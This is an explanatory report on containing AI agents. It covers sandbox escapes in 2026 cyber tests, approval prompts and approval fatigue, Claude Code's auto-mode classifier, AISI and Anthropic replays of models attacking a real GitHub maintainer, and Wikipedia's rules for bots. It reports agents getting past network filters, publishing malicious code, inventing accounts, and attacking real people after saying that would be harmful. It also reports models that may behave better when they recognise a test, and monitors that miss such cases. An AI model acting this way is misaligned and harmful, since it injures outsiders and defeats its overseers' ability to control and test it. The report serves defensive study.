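All these controls depend on the network being configured the way the operator believes. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary on the 2026 incidents, distinguishes two ways this has gone wrong. One is a wrong setting, like the one behind the malicious PyPI package. Anthropic found three cases of models reaching real systems in more than 141,000 runs, and two of the organisations affected had not noticed until Anthropic told them. The other is an unknown flaw, such as the one OpenAI's agents exploited in a package-download proxy to reach Hugging Face. According to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent also got past a network filter on 20 September 2026.

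An operator can find a wrong setting by trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox before each run. That test won't reveal an unknown flaw, so the operator also needs to limit the damage such a flaw could do, with a second barrier outside the sandbox and monitoring that can stop a run.

Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants cyber tests to run without internet access by default, connected only to the model being tested, and evaluators to verify this before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. In Anthropic's own tests, a classifier looks for attempts to break out and for unexpected internet access. A flag blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's computing clusters also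 block all outgoing traffic by default.

### What AISI and governments changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. It promised that before restarting them it would tighten control of internet access, add monitoring during tests, and review how it designs tests and the environments they run in. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had made these changes by 1 October 2026, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI describes this as one phase of continuing work.

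In July, AISI had supplied internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Staff now have to justify providing that access. A test without it may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model, but AISI had relied on a general wish for realism, when the need for access depends on the particular test. For many tests, an allowlist of the sites where attackers find their tools could provide most of the benefit.

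Live monitoring fills the most obvious gap that the July incident exposed. The redesign matters because faulty tests can lead agents to act outside their permitted limits. Anthropic advises evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible. But AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, so better instructions alone are not enough.

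On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, including the standards body NIST, published similar voluntary guidance for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should restrict agents to a strict network allowlist and route necessary access through a monitored gateway. After an incident, they should confirm that the allowlist, monitoring and shutdown controls work before restarting any agent.

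The Australian government followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*. It advises organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, to use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It covers cyber tests, particularly those where an agent can run code or has network access, or where testers have weakened the model's safeguards. For agents in everyday use, such as one that answers a company's email, Australia refers operators to its earlier advice on adopting agents.

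## How exceptions are approved

The policy in the calendar example stopped the agent from commenting on bug report 412. Suppose the agent has found the cause of the crash, and the operator wants the project's maintainers to know. The operator can approve this one comment, write a rule that allows certain comments in advance, or let an automated reviewer decide.

### Confirmations, standing grants and automated reviewers

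A confirmation covers one action. For example, the agent prepares a comment, the software pauses, and a person approves or refuses it. That person can see exactly what the agent will post, but has to be available at that moment and decide again for each new comment.

A standing grant approves a group of actions in advance. The operator might let the agent post up to three comments a day on the calendar project's bug reports until Friday, and software can enforce those limits without asking anyone. Because the operator approves the comments before the agent writes them, a grant works best where the risk depends more on the destination and number of messages than on their wording. A grant can also allow more than it seems to. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an option to always allow the company's browser agent to act on a particular site. On GitHub, that would cover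 posting comments as well as reading them.

An automated reviewer is a classifier that reads each proposed action and decides whether to allow it in the person's place. It can check hundreds of actions a day without interrupting anyone, but it has to infer what the person would have allowed.

### What a good confirmation shows

A prompt that asks only "Allow the agent to use GitHub?" gives the operator almost nothing to judge. A better one for the comment on report 412 would look like this:

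```
POST THIS COMMENT?
Account:       example-ltd-agent
Destination:   calendar-lib, bug report 412 (public)
Also reaches:  14 followers, by email
Text:          "The crash comes from line 88, which assumes
               that every year has 365 days."
Valid for:     10 minutes, for this text only
```

The software should ask the operator for approval just before the agent posts, because an operator who is asked at the start of the task has to approve a comment without seeing it. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate browsers and desktops, recommends letting the agent do as much safe work as it can and then pausing immediately before the risky step.

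Approval should lapse if the text, account or destination changes, just as a program that checks drafts has to publish exactly the text it checked. Sample code in the current version of OpenAI's guide checks an approved click again, because the page may have changed since the approval. A time limit also helps, since a maintainer might close the report before anyone answers the prompt.

An accurate approval prompt can still fail to show a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the file it will send. The final approval prompt shows a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, but not the file's contents.

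In the study, 80 volunteers reviewed simulated requests through one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
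| The inputs, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two interfaces ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. The analysis was exploratory, and reviewers with the best interface still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The result suggests that the prompt for a public comment should also warn the operator if the text draws on a private file.

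Some systems let the reviewer edit an action as well as approve or refuse it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who may change its details before it runs. An operator could then correct an agent's comment instead of rejecting it and waiting for another draft.

### How products treat email, posts and new accounts

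OpenAI and Anthropic restrict different actions. The table compares OpenAI's advice to developers as of June 2026 with the rules for Claude in Chrome as of August.

| Action | OpenAI's advice | Claude in Chrome, manual approval | Claude in Chrome, automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Ask immediately before sending | The user approves a plan, which may cover it | An automated check decides, and may ask the user |
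| Post in public | Ask immediately before posting | The same | The same |
| Register an account | Not named, but submitting a form as the user or solving a CAPTCHA needs confirmation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Anthropic therefore has the firmer rule on creating accounts, and OpenAI has the firmer rule on messages and public writing, though that rule protects strangers only if developers build it into their agents. In Claude in Chrome, a user can also skip all approvals, which leaves no automatic check on the agent's actions. Anthropic says the ban on creating accounts still applies in that mode, but this presumably depends on the model following it.

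In manual mode, Claude in Chrome asks the user to approve a plan that lists sites and steps. It then works within the plan without confirming every step, but asks again before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. The list of actions that always need explicit permission doesn't include sending email or posting, although Anthropic advises users to watch closely when Claude sends messages as them. When Anthropic introduced the browser agent in 2025, it gave publishing as an example of a high-risk action that Claude would ask about first. The side panel now defaults to automatic approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

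OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, asked for confirmation before critical actions and refused some high-risk tasks, according to the *Operator System Card*. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI expanded these controls for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent.

Users may get less control than permission settings seem to offer. Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic products in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode had no such settings for its remote browser and used Gmail freely. In the Claude chatbot, the researchers chose "Needs approval", but Claude created a harmless email draft without asking.

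### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would accept 99 per cent of prompts if 99 in 100 were harmless. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks while the company's research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers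 weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers protecting real data. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves any code inside the script.

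Approval prompts can hold people's attention when they cover a whole plan instead of a single action. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users probably reject some of those plans because they want a different approach, not because they have safety concerns. But a plan at least gives them enough context to disagree.

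Attackers could deliberately tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier. In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check. The classifier reviews almost all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, before they run.

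The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. A persuasive excuse from the agent or a hidden instruction on a web page therefore can't influence it directly. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about those. By default, the classifier treats only the project the user is working on as trusted, and its rules block actions such as sending data to a service the user never named.

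Anthropic tested the full system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, and it blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real cases and 1.8 per cent of the artificial attempts, but it blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless calls.

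In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. One user asked Claude to "clean up" a pull request, and the classifier wrongly treated this as permission to overwrite its history. The same error could easily affect messages to outsiders. If a user writes "sort this out with the supplier", a classifier might treat that as permission to email everyone at the supplier's company.

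In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands the testers had faced. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 17 per cent miss rate, because the experiment used clearly dangerous commands and a later version of the system. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully.

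In one of Anthropic's own incidents, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the restriction. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps.

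### Rules that leave the decision for later

Standing grants should reduce prompts, but only if people are willing to decide in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action, and another reviewed only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money and sending or publishing information.

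The people who wrote rules blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent for those asked to approve every action and 54 per cent for those helped by the automated reviewer. Only the difference between the rule-writers and those asked to approve every action remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It isn't possible to tell from Yan's study why they were more lenient. The study was also a simulation, in which participants faced no consequences for mistakes.

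The categories may have been too broad for a firm answer, since "never send or publish" would also have blocked messages the task required. Yan suggests that software could notice repeated approvals for one recipient and offer to allow that recipient automatically. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines. A system that learned from them could permanently allow something the user approved without paying attention. It is safer for the person to confirm each new rule and for each rule to expire.

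### The arithmetic of fewer prompts

Suppose an agent makes *n* requests a day, a share *h* of them is harmful, and a reviewer who sees them all catches a share *c* of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that go through is

n × h × (1 − c).

If 1 per cent of 200 daily requests are harmful, the reviewer sees two harmful requests a day. A reviewer who catches 5 per cent of these, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, lets through an average of 1.9 a day.

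Now suppose rules allow 180 private actions, such as reading files and saving drafts, and the software requests approval only for the 20 that would affect outsiders. If the rules miss one harmful action in ten, 0.2 harmful actions a day go through unseen and 1.8 reach the reviewer. The catch rates in the remaining rows of the table are assumed, except for the 17 per cent, which is the testers' rate early in a session.

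| Design | Prompts a day | Share caught by the reviewer | Harmful actions that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 200 | 5% | 1.90 |
| Ask only about outside effects | 20 | 17% | 1.69 |
| The same, with fuller prompts | 20 | 60% | 0.92 |
| The same, and refuse all new accounts | Under 20 | 60% | 0.68 |

Cutting the number of prompts barely helps by itself. Most of the gain comes from giving the reviewer a fuller prompt and time to read it. Reviewing 20 prompts at a minute each takes 20 minutes, compared with about 33 minutes for 200 prompts at ten seconds each. The 60 per cent catch rate is plausible but unproven. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 76 per cent of unsafe requests with the best interface, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which probably made them more suspicious than a reviewer who rarely sees an unsafe request.

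The last row assumes that a third of the harmful requests reaching the reviewer are attempts to register accounts. If the task never needs a new account, the software can refuse these requests automatically.

Showing the reviewer fewer prompts can also make things worse if the rules select the wrong ones. If only one in 20 harmful requests reaches the reviewer, even a perfect reviewer does no better than the tired one who saw all 200. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that the safest policy is to ask about some actions but not all.

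### Whether approval gives control

A user who clicks "approve" on a harmful post has formally agreed to it, which makes the user easy to blame even if the prompt was unreadable or the hundredth that day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy and foreseeing the consequences of its actions. Feeling in control does not guarantee protection either, since participants in all three of Yan's groups reported high control, including the group that blocked the least.

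One reply is that narrow grants require fewer decisions, so users can make each one properly. Progent's tests offer some support, since few policy changes needed a person's approval. But as Yan's results show, users still have to decide whenever a rule requires the agent to ask. Users also need to be able to withdraw a grant. Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw access to a folder in the Claude Cowork desktop app. Old sessions kept their permissions, which applied again when the researchers reopened them.

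The objection therefore applies strongly to frequent, uninformative prompts and much less to an occasional prompt with full details. Whoever designs the system also decides how many prompts to show and what to put in them. If an operator requires an employee to approve 200 actions a day, it has little basis for blaming that employee for missing a problem with one of them.

### The person nobody asks

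All three arrangements mainly protect the operator or user. A confirmation step checks whether the user wants to send the message, and Claude Code's classifier checks whether the user authorised it, but neither establishes whether the recipient wants it. A well-meaning reviewer might easily have approved the polite thank-you email to Rob Pike, for example.

People who approve an agent's actions may give less weight to other people's interests than to their own. In Yan's study, participants approved an unrequested phone call to an airport, which would take up an employee's time, in 98 of 109 prompts. They approved an unrequested public post saying that the user was travelling, which would reveal the user's whereabouts, in only 35 of 109. But airports expect calls from travellers, so these two examples can't show that people care less about others' interests.

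A confirmation can alert the reviewer to some of the third party's interests. It could show that the recipient has never written to the operator, or that a software project doesn't accept contributions from agents. If the send policy described earlier blocks a message outright, the software shouldn't offer an "approve" button.

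## Relying on the model's own restraint

Tool lists, network rules and approval prompts deal with an action after an agent has tried to take it. Developers also train models not to attempt disallowed actions. Two sets of experiments on Claude Mythos 5, published in September and October 2026, show how well that training held once a task became difficult.

### How developers ask for restraint

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which they have the model attempt many tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is to repair a program, the score might depend on whether the program passes its tests. Such scores reward finishing the task, so developers add training that rewards good conduct. Anthropic describes its alignment training as work on methods, environments and datasets for making Claude helpful, harmless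 and honest. These aims can conflict when the only remaining way to finish a task would harm a stranger. An agent that stops at that point has failed the task, but the training has to score stopping higher than finishing.

Developers use behaviour documents to set out how they want their models to act. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stay within the scope of what it has been asked and authorised to do, take special care with potentially destructive actions, and not deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, as of September 2025, models should work within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the sub-goals they may pursue, the side effects the user will accept and when they must pause for approval. This scope resembles a grant of permission, but the model itself has to detect when it reaches the limit.

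Usage policies govern the people who run agents. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) gives examples of prohibited uses. Customers may not have agents "create or manage multiple accounts to evade detection or circumvent platform safeguards", impersonate people without consent or spam government services. These examples describe abuse, so they don't include emailing a stranger politely or registering a single account for an ordinary purpose. Anthropic can act against a customer who breaks the policy, but that is little help when an agent opens a second account on its own initiative.

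Finally, an operator can tell the agent what not to do. This often works. The AI Village agents stopped emailing strangers once the organisers told them to. But OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its internal models had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. Operators also leave limits out of their instructions. In the cyber tests that led Claude models to break into real systems, none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, according to Anthropic's September assessment of those incidents.

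### Replaying the attack

On 23 October 2026 AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real GitHub project and invented a reviewer to vouch for it. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, quotes Anthropic calling this "a serious failure of alignment".

Both organisations replayed the incident. In a replay, researchers restore the record of a run up to a chosen moment, sometimes change part of it, and let a model continue from there. They repeat this many times to see how often the model acts the same way and which changes affect its behaviour.

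Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays from one particular point, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The researchers then edited Mythos 5's own notes, before the attack began, to add a warning that its actions could harm real people. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell to 13 per cent.

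Once an attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays. Explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5 per cent. Anthropic calls this tendency to continue "momentum" and attributes it to the model's progress notes, in which the model treated its chosen strategy as already validated.

Such notes strongly influence long tasks. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically replaces the full record of the work with a summary that the model writes, a step called compaction. Any mistake in the summary carries over into the next stretch of work. In the July incident, Mythos 5's summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. Järviniemi and colleagues, who carried out AISI's investigation, replaced these words with neutral ones before running their experiments, so the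 misleading labels can't explain the results.

AISI's team restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They added up to 16 statements to the summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet access responded to whatever the model did next. The team ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

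With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. AISI counted preparing a harmful action as continuing, so not every run ended with an attempt to deliver the code. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The direct prohibition therefore worked far better than 16 pieces of information from which the model could have inferred it. This supports telling agents plainly what they may not do, but a failure rate of 12 per cent is still far too high for an irreversible action. AISI points out that an operator would often put such an instruction in the main prompt, where it may work better than in the model's notes.

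Anthropic's warning about real people cut the attack rate by 70 percentage points, but similar information made no difference in AISI's replays. Timing is a plausible explanation, because Anthropic gave its warning before the attack had begun, while AISI gave the information when the malicious code was nearly ready to submit. If so, a barrier is more useful at the start of a plan than at the end. A rule against registering accounts applies early, before the agent has a proposal to defend.

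When models in AISI's replays didn't continue the attack, they typically did nothing about the damage the agent had already done to the maintainer.

### Answers and actions

AISI's team also interrupted the task to ask the models direct questions. When its summary included about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often as before.

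Mythos 5 was one of six models, out of seven in AISI's main comparison, that frequently attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The others were Anthropic's other three, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The seventh model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The finding depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

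An operator can't find out how an agent will behave by asking it. The agent may answer correctly that it shouldn't email strangers, then email them anyway several hours into a task.

Models often gave poor explanations for attacking, and AISI listed 15 that it judged clearly invalid. In the most common one, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant. Mythos 5 also treated the maintainer's invitation to contribute as bait, and the clock's 2026 date as a sign of an artificial environment. All 15 errors supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

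Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion depends partly on whether it lets the task go ahead. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Anthropic found something similar in the PyPI incident, where Mythos 5 published a malicious package. Its researchers showed the agent's tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, without giving them the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the agent had been.

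The source of the habit is less clear. AISI's researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish, but they had no access to the training process. Anthropic had access but found no definitive cause. It found biased reasoning in its training records, but this reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding it.

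### How often different models attacked

To find out whether the July incident was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios. In each, an agent had to break into a permitted target and started with a summary of earlier failed attempts. AISI measured how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders, such as the maintainers of free software.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave in other runs for not doing so |
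|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be hard to carry out, so it might attack if doing so were easier. The scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra also need caution. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

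Anthropic's September simulations produced higher rates. One recreated the PyPI incident as a faulty exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate was about 30 per cent, although AISI had found that they attacked in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. The results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios and the definitions of harm differ, but they show that a low rate in one simulation is a poor guide to the rate in another.

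Anthropic's tests before releasing Mythos 5 did not predict what happened in July. In the system card, Anthropic rated the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and reported the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. That benchmark measures whether an attacker can redirect an agent, but no attacker did so in July.

### Why newer models did better

Anthropic's models improved markedly after Mythos 5, and there are two main explanations. Better training may have made the newer models more careful about harming outsiders, or they may have become better at recognising tests of their conduct and held back for that reason. In the second case, they could behave much worse in real work than in tests.

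AISI found evidence that the second explanation is at least possible. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Opus 5.5 also showed more of this awareness in the replays, and the awareness generally led models not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment.

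Anthropic has some evidence that training helps. When its researchers added more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning, the models showed less biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Anthropic thinks this may account for some of the improvement. But biased reasoning is only part of what went wrong in July, and the company is cautious about its own simulations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the runs can't show what either model would do to a target it took to be real.

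Looking only at runs in which the model never mentions a test can help show whether a newer model attacks less because it was trained better or because it recognises tests. Suppose an older model attacks in 60 of 100 runs and never mentions a test. A newer model mentions a test in 80 of its 100 runs and attacks in none of those. If it attacks in 12 of the other 20, its rate in those runs is also 60 per cent, and test awareness could explain the whole improvement. If it attacks in only one of the 20, better training seems more likely.

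A model may recognise a test without writing that down, which weakens this comparison. Mythos 5 suggested unprompted that it was in an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the task had been for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. The question itself may have suggested some of those answers.

A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of a model that differ only in their alignment exercises, then measuring how often each attacks and recognises a test. If one copy attacked less often but recognised tests just as often, the difference could be attributed to its exercises. More realistic simulations, which AISI is working on, would also help, as would records of ordinary use, where most of what an agent does is not a test.

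Models can mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings aren't real.

### Trained restraint and outside limits

Trained restraint can cover situations that rule writers didn't foresee. A rule can limit an agent to one comment on one bug report, but it can't detect that the comment is cruel or reveals something told in confidence. Restraint also applies wherever the model acts, including in a shell or a browser, where rules about tools are weakest.

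A model's own restraint also sometimes works when everything else has failed. In one of the real break-ins Anthropic assessed, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic replayed the run, the model usually carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. In replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

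Serious failures seem to be rare. After the first incidents were discovered, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found four incidents of this severity. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access. In most of the others, the agent probably could not reach outsiders, so the low count is partly due to containment.

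An agent willing to hold back also needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after finding that it couldn't abort its task. An operator can avoid this by giving every agent a tool that ends the task and reports why.

Outside limits have the advantage that they don't depend on the agent's reasoning. A network rule that blocks public posts works in the thirtieth hour of a task as well as in the first, whatever the agent has concluded about whether the people involved are real. An operator can also test the rule beforehand by trying to post. No comparable test exists for restraint, which in the replays varied with the wording of the notes and how far the attack had gone. Outside limits also fail, through wrong settings and unknown flaws, and then only the model's conduct protects strangers.

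Using both restraint and rules is clearly better than using either alone, but they can fail together. An agent intent on finishing its task will look for gaps in the rules, so the rules are tested hardest in the runs where restraint fails. Monitors can also repeat the model's mistakes. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found they would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably.

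Järviniemi and colleagues describe alignment as only one measure against this kind of behaviour. They consider it essential to secure test environments so well that a model will fail if it tries to exceed its task or harm outsiders. Anthropic likewise believes its own incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, though it still wants Claude to behave well when other protections fail.

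Many everyday agents can't work in isolation because they need access to sites that strangers use. Their operators can still apply AISI's principle to particular actions. For example, an agent that answers bug reports has to use its own judgement about what to write, but it doesn't need to be able to open a second account.

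## What platforms allow agents to do

Some operators, like the one behind the agent MJ Rathbun, set hardly any limits on their agents. The main check on those agents is then the rules of the platforms and projects they visit, such as matplotlib's. Platforms also encounter agents whose operators meant to contain them and failed.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said it had found activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), almost all of the agents' edits were tests on practice pages. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so the agents could fetch data from other websites through it. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

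The agents also made millions of automated requests for data. They sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a service that searches Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Reading can burden a platform too, and rules about edits don't prevent that. Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies at least to make their agents easy to identify, so website owners can choose how agents use their services.

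### Wikipedia's approval for each task

Wikipedia required approval for bots long before language models could edit. On the English edition, the person running a bot files a request describing its task, and a group of volunteers reviews it, often after a short trial. Approval covers only that task. Under the bot policy as it stood in May 2024, approval lapses if neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years. This approval resembles the grants described earlier, except that it comes from the community that would have to fix the bot's mistakes.

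The policy also covers bots that make edits at other users' request. It recommends that these edits appear under the requesting user's account. A bot that uses its own account must disclose who asked for the edit.

Editors who use partly automated tools may need approval too. The policy, as quoted on Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group talk page, is more likely to treat editing as a bot's work if it is fast, high-volume or lightly supervised. An agent can avoid the first two signs by editing at a person's pace, and other editors can't easily see how closely anyone supervises it.

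In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist wrote several Wikipedia articles on AI and forecasting, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style as AI-generated. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw and added a notice to its profile. An editor blocked it. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I'm Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the agent later wrote on a blog that it had not applied for approval and that the block was fair. The agent also wrote that its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it had chosen the articles itself and nobody had approved its changes.

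Editors also tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters meant to trigger Claude's safety features. The string seemed to work the first time but failed a few days later, and one editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. Platforms can't rely on this kind of stop signal because operators can change their agents to ignore it.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent and blocked its account too. It had ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Editors caught both accounts fairly easily, but these reports would not include an agent that nobody noticed.

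The same month, Wikipedia's editors adopted a broader rule on AI text. According to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, the old guideline prohibited only using AI to write new articles from scratch. The new one also bars editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to translate or to refine their own writing under human review. Because the rule applies to the text, editors can remove a generated article without establishing whether a person or an agent submitted it.

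Agents could still help Wikipedia without editing it. In June, its co-founder Jimmy Wales told AFP that they might alert editors to niche news that people would otherwise miss, and editors would then decide what to write (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

### X's consent from recipients

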